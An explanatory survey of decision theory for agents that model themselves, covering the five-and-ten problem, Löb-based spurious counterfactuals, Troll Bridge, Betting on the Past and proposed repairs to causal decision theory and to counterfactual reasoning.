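Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how such an agent can go wrong in a very easy problem. It may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the agent's output and U its payoff. The agent knows the code of both itself and the world:

```
Agent
1  search for a proof of "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
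2  if there is a proof with x > y: output 5
3  otherwise: output 10

World
4  if A = 5:  U = 5
5  if A = 10: U = 10
```

In line 1, x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and the agent stops searching after a fixed time. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though we would expect it to find no proof that the 5 is better, reach line 3 and take the 10.

Part of the explanation is the meaning of "if" in logic. The sentence "if A = 10 then U = 0" is false only when A is 10 and U is not 0. If the agent takes the 5, the sentence is true, whatever U would have been had it taken the 10. An agent that knew it would take the 5 could therefore prove that taking the 10 yields nothing. But this does not explain why it would take the 5.

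Löb's theorem fills that gap. It applies to theories strong enough to describe programs and proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It states that if such a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. A theory that could prove that conditional for every sentence P would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

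1. Suppose P is provable and the search is long enough to find a proof.
2. Since 5 > 0, line 2 makes the agent output 5.
3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove P.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

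P is true, but its second half is true only because the agent rejects the 10, which it does because it has proved P. *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines this kind of conditional as an unduly low evaluation of an action, where the evaluation is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. More time to think does not help, since a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

An agent that uses probabilities has a different problem if it is certain of its choice. To estimate its chance of getting $10 if it takes the $10, it divides the probability of "A = 10 and U = 10" by the probability of "A = 10". If it is certain that it will take the $5, both probabilities are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

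### Which proof searches are vulnerable?

The agent above takes the 10 by default and the 5 only if it finds a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions pay, then takes the better one according to that proof. Its choice depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly proves from lines 4 and 5 that each bill pays its face value, and it takes the 10. If someone rewrites the world's code so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse, those proofs become longer while the spurious ones hardly change, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

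Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a search that an agent can use on itself without making the error. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an action that provably leads there, and it takes the first such action it finds.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent starts with the outcome U = 10. If it found a proof of "if A = 5 then U = 10", it would take the 5 and the world would pay 5. PA can prove what these programs output, so it would prove both U = 10 and U = 5. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists. The agent does find a proof of "if A = 10 then U = 10", and takes the 10.

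The original agent was vulnerable because it could reject an action after proving that the action was bad, and the rejection kept the "if" part false, so the prediction was never tested. Soares and Fallenstein's agent acts only on proofs that an action leads to a good outcome. Acting on such a proof makes the "if" part true, so the agent gets that outcome if PA's theorems are true.

The same search can fail badly when it analyses another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that can output High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always outputs Low. The search can prove that the program never outputs Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If it checks Med before High, it then returns Med as the best action. The search must also determine whether any proof exists, which no computer can do in general, so Soares and Fallenstein offer it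 as a definition of good choice and not as a practical program.

### Keeping the agent from knowing its choice

Another repair is to prevent the agent from proving that it will reject an action. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it. This makes the agent like Ismael's box, except that the predictions it defies are its own proofs. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take the 10. The agent would find the proof and take the 10, and PA could prove that too. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that the agent will not take the 10.

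No agent can be sure that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that this uncertainty makes such a rule unnecessary. First, an agent that is 95 per cent certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious reasoning on the assumption that it does. Second, a small chance of taking an action does not make the agent's estimate for that action sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other stupid things, so it goes left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

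An agent can get real evidence by exploring, which means occasionally taking an action at random. If it plays similar games often enough, it will sometimes take the 10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

Exploration still gives the wrong answer in some cases, because doing something at random can have different results from doing it as a policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may overlook the theft as a freak event. Stealing will then look profitable to the agent, even though it would not get the job if it stole as a policy.

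*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version with the two bills, in which the agent gets a large extra reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent is about to explore. The reward on each round is therefore the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the agent learns that taking the 10 always earns $5 more. It ends up almost always taking the 10, so it misses out on the large reward.

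Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the lengths of proofs could separate genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* disputes this using a world where one action yields 5 and the other yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The same idea is now better known as a story about a troll.

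### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, making the payoff −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

An agent that acts only on proofs will not cross if the troll counts inconsistent logic as a dumb reason. This is understandable, because a consistent theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. Suppose it is certain of whatever it can prove and uses a version of the chicken rule:

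```
1  if P(cross) = 0: cross
2  if P(not cross) = 0: don't cross
3  otherwise: take the action with the higher expected payoff
           (if they are equal, don't cross)
```

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of line 1. But the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose I cross.
2. Line 3 cannot be the reason, because not crossing pays 0.
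3. So I crossed because of line 1, the troll blew up the bridge, and crossing paid −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10.

The agent is now certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it wades through the stream, however small the loss from the explosion would be. If that loss were only 0.000001, an agent that gave itself even a 1 per cent chance of crossing for a good reason would expect to gain about 0.1 by crossing.

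Exploration doesn't help if the troll counts a random crossing as dumb. *Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an agent that gradually learns probabilities for mathematical statements could cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then stop for good once it discovered the argument. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning will cross and keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to be good enough.

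Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it has the kind of code described above, its crossing really would be a sign that something had gone wrong. One reader agreed that an observer should infer this on seeing the agent step onto the bridge, but denied that the agent should use the inference when deciding whether to cross. A chess example from the same discussion supports this reader's view. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She rejects the winning line because she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. Her rule about queens may be good evidence about strangers, but it gives her no reason to expect to bungle the checkmate herself, because she has already seen why the move works.

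*Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22. Agents that reason logically need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than problems like the troll bridge, but the rule allows a new kind of bad proof. The bridge is an artificial case and may be too hard, but it shows that an agent can be ignorant of its choice and still assign absurd payoffs to its options, so ignorance alone does not make "would" calculations reliable.

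### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of an agent built to predict itself. The agent considers many hypotheses about which "universe" it lives in, each covering both what it will do and what it will observe. After every step, it updates on both its own action and the observation that followed.

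When this agent plans with full foresight, it ignores its prediction of what it will do. For each action, it supposes that it takes that action, discards the hypotheses that don't fit, and calculates the reward it expects under the rest. Expecting to take the 5 therefore does not by itself lower its estimate for the 10. The method requires every policy to have a well-defined value, which Meulemans and colleagues ensure with a condition they call "grain of uncertainty". If the agent also gives enough weight to the true universe among its hypotheses, its predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth.

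This avoids the 0/0 problem, but the agent's estimates for actions it rejects can still be badly wrong. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.98 to a universe in which it takes the 5 and gets $5, 0.005 to one in which it takes the 10 and gets $10, and 0.015 to one in which it takes the 10 and gets nothing. If it supposes that it takes the 10, only the last two remain, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Its estimate for the 10 is then $2.50, so it takes the 5, and getting $5 gives it no evidence about whether the 10 would have yielded $10 or nothing. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence result concerns the history that the agent actually produces. They prove that several such agents playing together come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can by its own beliefs, and those beliefs could include a mistake like this one.

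Other recent results are mixed. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. Their version predicts its actions and observations together, and they set out to prove that it fails in ways that researchers had described only informally. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) are more hopeful about the related problem of when an agent will keep its properties over time. They sketch positive results for agents that maximize expected payoff, whereas Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Troll Bridge suggests that using probabilities will not remove every such obstacle.

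### When self-knowledge does harm

Self-knowledge makes "would" calculations harmful when an agent judges an option's value based on a conclusion about its present choice, or about what that choice would reveal about the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent evaluates taking the 10 based on the fact that it takes the 5. The agent at the bridge never learns what it will do, but it evaluates crossing based on what crossing would reveal about its reasoning.

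Knowing its own choice does an agent no harm if the knowledge comes from a comparison that did not rely on already knowing the choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who know they will take $10 over $5 might think something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". They still take the $10 because they can also see that $5 is less money.

Predicting one's later choices can be an advantage. Someone considering a year's gym membership should take into account that she will probably stop going in March. Meulemans and colleagues describe a second kind of agent that makes such predictions. It compares its current actions by looking one step ahead, and uses its model of itself to predict what it will do after that.

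The fruit program avoids all these errors by leaving its own code out of its model of the world. That is safe on its ledge, but an agent that leaves out its own code also leaves out anything else that depends on it, such as the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem.

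## What should an agent suppose about the world when it considers an action it will not take?

An agent that includes its own code in its model of the world has to settle what else would be different if it acted differently. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, if determinism is true, we cannot vary a choice while holding fixed both the past and the laws of nature. So the agent must suppose a different past or different laws, or use a model that leaves out the conflict. Which of these it does can determine whether it wins or loses money.

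### Four ways to suppose a different action

David Lewis kept the past the same and changed the laws of nature. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with a button on Nixon's washing machine. Nixon does not press the button, and we ask what would have happened if he had. Lewis considers worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before Nixon would have pressed it. Then a "small miracle" occurs, in which a neuron fires that did not fire in our world. This violates our laws, and it leads Nixon to press the button. From then on our laws hold again, so his clothes are ready an hour later.

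Cian Dorr, whose blinking example showed the conflict between past and laws, holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. On his view, if Nixon had pressed the button, the world would have been different at every earlier time too, though Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the differences might be very small.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl works with models that contain neither the whole past nor the laws of physics. In *Decision theory*, Salamon applies his method to her puzzle and illustrates it with four variables:

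```
Season → Sunny → Beach-goers ← Day of the week
```

An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Suppose last Wednesday was cloudy, and we want to know how many people would have gone to the beach if it had been sunny. We can find out in three steps:

1. Fill in the known facts that the question leaves alone. Here, the day is Wednesday.
2. Set "Sunny" to "yes" by hand and cut the arrow that leads into it from "Season".
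3. Recompute whatever lies downstream, which here is the number of beach-goers.

If sunny Wednesdays draw 300 people and cloudy ones 50, the answer is 300. (For a question about one particular day, Pearl's full method also uses what happened on that day. If 100 people came despite the clouds, there may have been a festival.)

An intervention differs from learning a fact because it cuts the arrow. Suppose summer and winter are equally likely, and 80 per cent of summer days are sunny but only 30 per cent of winter days are. Learning that a day was sunny raises the probability that it was in summer from 50 to 73 per cent. Setting "Sunny" by hand leaves the probability at 50 per cent, because making a day sunny would not make it summer. An agent that treats its own action as an intervention therefore works out the action's effects but infers nothing from the action about its causes.

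An agent can also suppose that a fixed computation has a different output. *Can you control the past?* describes two perfect copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs and play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one copy supposes that only its own action changes, the other copy may still defect in the situation it imagines. If it supposes that the program outputs "cooperate" on this input, both copies cooperate in that situation. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

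### Betting on the Past

All four readings give the same answer about the washing machine. They differ on a bet that Ahmed devised, now known as "Betting on the Past". Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

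P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She can never win or lose $10.

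Standard CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. It estimates each bet by what would happen if she took it, and on Lewis's reading the state of the world in 10 million BC would be the same either way. P refers to the actual laws, so a small miracle today cannot change its truth either. If p is Suzie's probability for P, the two estimates are:

- Bet 1: 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: 1p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

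The estimate for Bet 1 is $9 higher than the estimate for Bet 2, whatever p is. If p is 0.5, the estimates are $4.50 and −$4.50. The $10 is in the calculation because it counts worlds in which the past determined that Suzie would lower her hand, but a neuron broke the laws of nature and she raised it. Suzie is certain she does not live in one of those worlds.

Pearl's method gives the same result if the graph contains P as a cause of Suzie's action, since cutting the arrow into the action does not change P. But on Dorr's reading, the distant past would have been different if she had acted differently. Her estimates are then −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, which are the amounts she would receive.

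Drescher has a similar example, in which you want the remote past to have had whatever property it needed for the laws of nature to lead from it to your raising your hand now. If you raise your hand, the past will turn out to have had that property. You do not cause this, but Drescher thinks it can still be your reason for raising your hand. A causal decision theorist need not object, because CDT is indifferent about whether you raise it if nothing else is at stake. Ahmed adds a drawback to the action, so CDT is no longer indifferent.

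### Bets on the laws

Lewis's reading also leads to strange advice about science. In another of Ahmed's cases, which Kment discusses, an agent is confident that L, a deterministic theory of nature, is true. The agent must either assert L or deny it, and wants only to say something true. Suppose the agent gives L a probability of 0.9, thinks it is as likely to assert L as to deny it whether or not L is true, and assumes that if L is false, L would be false whatever the agent said.

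In the worlds where L is true and the agent asserts it (0.45), the assertion is true. In the worlds where L is true and the agent denies it (also 0.45), asserting L would have required a miracle, so L would have been false and so would the assertion. Asserting L therefore gets a value of only 0.45. Denying L gets 0.55. Of this, 0.1 comes from the worlds where L is false anyway, and 0.45 comes from the worlds where L is true and the agent asserts it, because a denial there would have required a miracle and L would have been false. CDT therefore advises the agent to deny L, even though the agent is 90 per cent sure that L is true.

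Supposing a different past instead of different laws gives sensible advice in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment has a bet on which this approach also fails. The payoffs are the same as in Betting on the Past, but P is now the proposition that the laws, combined with yesterday's actual state, determine that the agent keeps its arm down. If the laws would be the same whatever the agent did, so would P's truth value, and CDT again recommends the bet that is sure to lose. So someone can design a bet to exploit the agent whether it holds fixed the past or the laws.

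In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga considers decision theories that evaluate an action by supposing that the agent takes it, however they interpret that supposition. He concludes that none of them can recommend both betting on a well-supported deterministic theory and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. If he is right, causal decision theorists cannot avoid the difficulty just by finding a better reading of "would".

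### Do these cases count against CDT?

Schwarz denies that Betting on the Past is a serious problem for CDT. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch. 5), he asks how Billy would settle the bet. If Billy watches Suzie's hand and infers whether P is true, her payoff depends on her hand, which she controls, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. To test CDT, we need a payoff that depends on the past itself.

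Schwarz therefore imagines someone who likes raising their hand but strongly wants the distant past to have been in a state that determines that they lower it now. He thinks they should raise it. The past state is in effect a prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. They would be glad to learn that it was the state they want, but they can't control that, whereas they can control whether they get the pleasure of raising their hand.

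The comparison with Newcomb's problem makes CDT's advice look much less foolish. But someone who takes both boxes against a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time may still get the million, while someone who raises their hand here can be certain that their stronger wish has not come true. A closer comparison is a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor, where the case for taking both boxes is weaker. Schwarz himself agrees that CDT's advice to deny a well-supported theory is wrong. He is tempted to say that there is no fact about what to do in either case, because "suppose I act differently" has no defined meaning there.

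Other defenders say that Suzie does not face a decision at all. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, discuss James Joyce's version of this reply. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can consider "rain" and "no rain", both of which leave the choice open. In Betting on the Past, the payoffs depend on a fact that settles the action, so Suzie can only find out what she is going to do. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each possible state of the world rules out just one of three actions:

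| | P (rules out A) | Q (rules out B) | R (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Action C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two actions remain open in every state, so the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. If the three states are equally likely, CDT values A at about 33 and the others at about 7. But the agent can take A only if P is false, and then A yields nothing. B and C each yield 10 whenever the agent can take them. This seems a convincing reply to Joyce, because the agent needs advice and CDT gives it bad advice.

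### Repairs and what they cost

Sandgren and Williamson propose keeping CDT's calculation but restricting its inputs. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent first discards every action-state combination that it knows would break the laws. For each action, it then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one. Finally, it calculates expected payoffs as CDT does. Suzie is left with only "P is false" for Bet 1 and only "P is true" for Bet 2, so Bet 1's expected payoff is −$1 and Bet 2's is $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent discards nothing and takes both boxes.

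This repair is simple but sensitive to tiny differences in confidence. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent certain that P's being true would settle which bet she takes, and equally certain that its being false would. If she may discard only what is certainly impossible, she discards nothing and goes back to Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and it is hard to see why 99 per cent should be enough when 98.99 per cent is not. Sandgren and Williamson describe both options without choosing between them. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they suggest different repairs, including one that lets agents consider impossible worlds.

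Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, wants to keep two claims that seem incompatible: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow's method is close to Pearl's. Suppose you could bet that the laws are violated. Let B be 1 if you bet, M be 1 if there is a violation, and W be 1 if you win, so that

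W = B × M.

In fact you do not bet and there is no violation, so B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we set B to 1 and leave M at 0. W is then 0, so you would have lost. A similar equation shows that you would have lost a bet that the initial conditions were different.

Gallow accepts that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and also that the initial conditions would have been the same. The drawback is that we can't combine these claims and say that both would have been true together. The laws and initial conditions determine your choice, so no correct model can contain all three as separate variables.

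Schwarz lists eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One is that, on Gallow's theory, you should bet that no law is violated and also bet that the initial conditions are what you think they are, but the theory doesn't settle whether to take a single bet equivalent to the two together. Another is that the theory may not keep the past fixed. Suppose a constant in the laws could have had either of two values. With the actual value, a war took place and you don't bet that it never happened, while with the other value and the same initial conditions, there was no war and you do make that bet. We can build a model that includes the initial conditions and the general form of the laws but leaves out the constant. If we hold those fixed and set your bet to "yes", the model implies that you win. So on Gallow's theory, if you had bet that the war never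 happened, it would never have happened.

Gallow has answered some of the other objections. Schwarz imagined someone who flips a coin with one hand if you bet and the other if you don't, and argued that Gallow's method wrongly holds the result of the flip fixed. Gallow replied that in a larger model, which includes the hand and the speed of the coin, your bet influences the result, so the smaller model was incorrect. This seems a fair answer, but it means that an agent can be misled by a small model until it finds the larger one.

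Kment's repair starts from the principle that an agent should never consider worlds that contradict facts it is certain of and cannot affect. Suzie is certain that the laws link raising her hand with P's being false, so she must keep that link when she supposes that she raises it. More generally, an agent should evaluate each action on the assumption that the action is compatible with everything the agent cannot affect. If it is certain that those facts determine its choice, this gives the same results as EDT, and if it is certain that they do not, the same results as CDT. An agent that is unsure takes a weighted average:

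U(A) = d × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − d) × (CDT's value for A).

Here d is the probability that the facts beyond the agent's influence determine its choice, given that they allow A. The EDT value is based on the assumption that these facts determine the choice, and the CDT value on the assumption that they do not.

Kment's theory handles all the bets above, but it makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on physics. With the payoffs and the 99 per cent accuracy from earlier, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both according to EDT, and $1,000 less according to CDT. If d is 1 per cent for each action, taking one box is better by 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800, and it remains better whenever d is above about 0.1 per cent. By this theory, then, anyone who gives determinism even a small chance should usually take one box, and a causal decision theorist may reasonably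 wonder how much of CDT the theory preserves.

In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, Calum McNamara (2024) traces the mistake to the assumption that "would" always holds the same facts fixed. He considers a bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and costs $1 if they do not. Anyone who accepts it is sure to win. But suppose you think there is only a 30 per cent chance that you will accept. On Lewis's reading, accepting is then worth 0.3 × $1 − 0.7 × $1 = −$0.40, so CDT tells you to decline because you doubt that you will accept. McNamara's version of CDT lets the meaning of the counterfactuals depend on the context. This is plausible as an account of English, since people do vary what they hold fixed when they say "would". It is harder to use as a design, because an engineer would still face the original question of which context applies to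 each decision.

### Salamon's three places to put the choice

Philosophers wanted one reading of "would" that gives good advice in every situation. Salamon instead presented Pearl's method as a way to build several kinds of agent, which differ in which variables they set by hand.

An agent of the first kind sets its action, so it has to treat the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem as independent of what it does. It therefore takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. Another kind sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements. The predictor has scanned this circuitry, so the graph has arrows from the innards to both the forecast and the action. The agent reasons that innards that lead it to take one box would also have caused the predictor to put the million in that box, so it takes one box.

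Finally, an agent can treat its algorithm as an abstract computation and set that computation's output, as Yudkowsky proposed in timeless decision theory. The graph has arrows from this output to the agent's action, to the forecasts of anyone who predicts the computation accurately, and to the actions of other agents that run it. The table compares the three agents in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in a sealed room, where neither copy's circuitry can affect the other's.

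| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Against a sealed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

Suppose the predictor goes by a coloured dot on each person's forehead, which happens to match people's choices 99 per cent of the time. If neither the circuitry nor the algorithm influences the dot, all three agents take both boxes, because none of them simply follows correlations, as an agent using EDT might.

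The two kinds of agent can also choose differently in Betting on the Past. Suzie's innards did not cause anything in 10 million BC, so an agent that sets its innards takes the losing bet, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent that sets its algorithm's output could win, but only if its graph has an arrow from the output to P. Someone might justify the arrow by arguing that P, like a forecast, is partly about what the algorithm does. Pearl's method does not supply the arrow, because it starts from a graph that somebody has already drawn.

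### Supposing that a computation has a different output

Arrows from a computation are hard to draw because the agent is supposing something impossible, such as that the fruit program, which outputs "right", outputs "left". Suppose a predictor ran a version of the program with the first three lines in a different order. If the original had output "left", it seems that the reordered version would have too. It is less clear whether the one-line program would have, since it also outputs "right" but does no calculation. Cutting arrows doesn't settle which other mathematical facts should change along with the output.

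Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents can avoid the problem. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, recommends the action that would have the best results if the agent's decision algorithm output it. Kocurek distinguishes two meanings of "the agent's decision algorithm", which the fruit program can illustrate. If the phrase means those seven lines exactly as written, it is mathematically impossible for the algorithm to output "left". If it means whatever program is in the agent's memory, the algorithm could have output "left", because the memory could have held a program with 50 instead of −100 in line 2.

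Kocurek thinks the ordinary meaning is enough for functional decision theory to give the advice its supporters want in Newcomb's problem. The ordinary meaning also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows exactly which algorithm their brain uses. An agent needs the impossible supposition if it knows its code and is certain it would be running that code whatever the output was. This may describe some artificial agents, including those in the five-and-ten problem, which can read their own code.

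For such agents, Kocurek lists several existing accounts of impossible suppositions. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek favours treating the agent as if it had reinterpreted its own words. On this view, someone who asks what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5 is considering a different use of the symbols and doesn't have to imagine a world where arithmetic fails.

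Reinterpretation also answers Schwarz's objection that an agent supposing a contradiction would have to give both a statement and its negation a probability of 1, which breaks the rules of probability. Kocurek separates the agent's word "not", which the agent may be using in an odd way, from the theorist's "not", which keeps its usual meaning. The probabilities can then obey those rules.

This makes impossible suppositions coherent, but an agent also has to know what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares noted that researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from data, but nothing similar for this problem. Kocurek answers that reinterpretation offers a general method. The agent looks for interpretations of its terms that make the supposition true, then checks whether the supposed consequence is also true under them. Kocurek adds that this is not yet a complete theory, because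 the range of possible interpretations is vast and agents consider only a few reasonable ones. Kocurek also suggests that machine learning could identify which graphs earn an agent the most across a range of typical situations. That would be a practical solution, but it would judge the graphs by their usefulness and not by whether they describe real dependencies.

### Does a "would" have to be true to be useful?

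Engineers often use causal models that leave out most of the physics. John Wentworth discusses an example in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*. When a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a supply that keeps the voltage at 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows through it. When the same resistor is connected to a source that keeps the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across it is 1 volt. The measurements are identical, but an engineer says that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and the current causes the voltage in the second.

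The two circuits respond differently if we replace the resistor with one of 2,000 ohms. With the voltage supply, the current falls to half a milliamp and the voltage stays at 1 volt. With the current source, the voltage rises to 2 volts and the current stays the same. Each causal model is correct for its own circuit because it correctly predicts the effect of the replacement, which we can check by replacing the resistor.

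One reader objected that this explains counterfactuals with more counterfactuals unless someone actually swaps the resistor. Someone replied, conceding that counterfactuals belong to our map of the world, not to the world itself, but adding that this leaves much less freedom than one might expect, since a map has to match the world to be useful. We can partly choose which questions a model should answer, but some groups of questions need far less information than others. A few numbers are enough to predict every voltage and current in a circuit, though they don't help predict how many protons are in a wire.

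A "would" calculation can therefore be useful without describing a complete possible world. When someone turns up a thermostat because the room would otherwise stay cold, their model leaves out whether it would have taken a miracle or a different past to keep their hand still. This doesn't matter, because the room would stay cold either way.

A simplification fails when it leaves out or wrongly holds fixed something the payoff depends on. Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's Betting on the Past are designed to make the payoff depend on such things, but in most everyday decisions it doesn't. Even in Betting on the Past, an agent could find out what the bets pay without choosing between Lewis's and Dorr's views. If Billy offered the bets to 100 people in Suzie's position, everyone who took Bet 1 would lose $1 and everyone who took Bet 2 would win $1.

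## Can an agent choose well without counterfactuals?

Suzie could also find out what Billy's bets pay by asking what will happen if she raises her hand, rather than what would happen if she raised it. She doesn't yet know which bet she will take, so both are open as far as she can tell. Since she is certain of determinism, she can work out that she will lose $1 if she raises her hand and win $1 if she lowers it. She takes Bet 2 without supposing a miracle or a different past.

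"If I raise my hand, I will lose $1" is an indicative conditional, an ordinary "if" sentence about something the speaker treats as open. Some authors think deliberation needs only conditionals of this kind.

### Bob in the shower

Decision theorists have usually held that deliberation needs counterfactuals. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought nobody could discuss decisions without them. Bonanno sides instead with the philosopher Keith DeRose, who holds that deliberation uses indicative conditionals. Someone who thinks "if I leave the office at 4, I will not be stuck in traffic" is still considering leaving at 4. The wording "if I were to leave at 4" draws attention to the possibility that he won't, perhaps because he has half decided to stay.

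Philosophers disagree about what indicative conditionals mean. Bonanno argues that the simplest candidate, the material conditional, is enough for deliberation. Read this way, "if A then X" means only "either not A, or X". His claim is bold because the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the $5 by reasoning with this same "if".

In Bonanno's example, Bob is in a cold hotel bathroom abroad and wants a hot shower. The right tap has a "c" on it and the left tap has no label. There are four possible worlds:

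| World | Left tap delivers | Bob turns on | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | cold water | left | cold water |
| β | hot water | left | hot water |
| γ | hot water | right | cold water |
| δ | cold water | right | hot water |

Bob takes "c" to mean "cold", so he rules out α and δ. "If I turn on the left tap, I will get hot water" is true in β, where he does both, and in γ, where he leaves the left tap alone. "If I turn on the right tap, I will get cold water" is also true in both worlds. He prefers hot water, so he turns on the left tap. A counterfactual version of his reasoning ("if I turned on the left tap, hot water would flow") picks the same tap on the basis of the same belief about the plumbing. (The hotel is in Italy, where "c" stands for *caldo*, or hot, so he gets cold water. Bonanno still counts his choice as rational, because it fits what he believed.)

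The method depends on the assumption that the agent thinks it might take any of the available actions. Suppose Bob were sure that he would turn on the left tap, so that β was the only world he considered possible. He would then believe "if I turn on the right tap, the hotel will explode", because he never turns on the right tap in β. If he also considers γ possible, he no longer believes this, because in γ he turns on the right tap and the hotel survives. Bonanno accepts a drawback of the assumption, which is that agents cannot know in advance that they are about to choose rationally. The assumption covers only the present choice, so Bob may still be sure that he will not jump out of the window tomorrow.

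If Bob thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will turn on the left tap, the material conditional "if I turn on the right tap, I will get hot water" has a probability of at least 90 per cent. So does "if I turn on the right tap, I will get champagne." Bonanno avoids this problem by putting the probability in the consequent, as in "if I turn on the right tap, the probability of hot water is 30 per cent." Bob checks this by looking only at the worlds in which he turns on the right tap, so the material conditional contributes very little.

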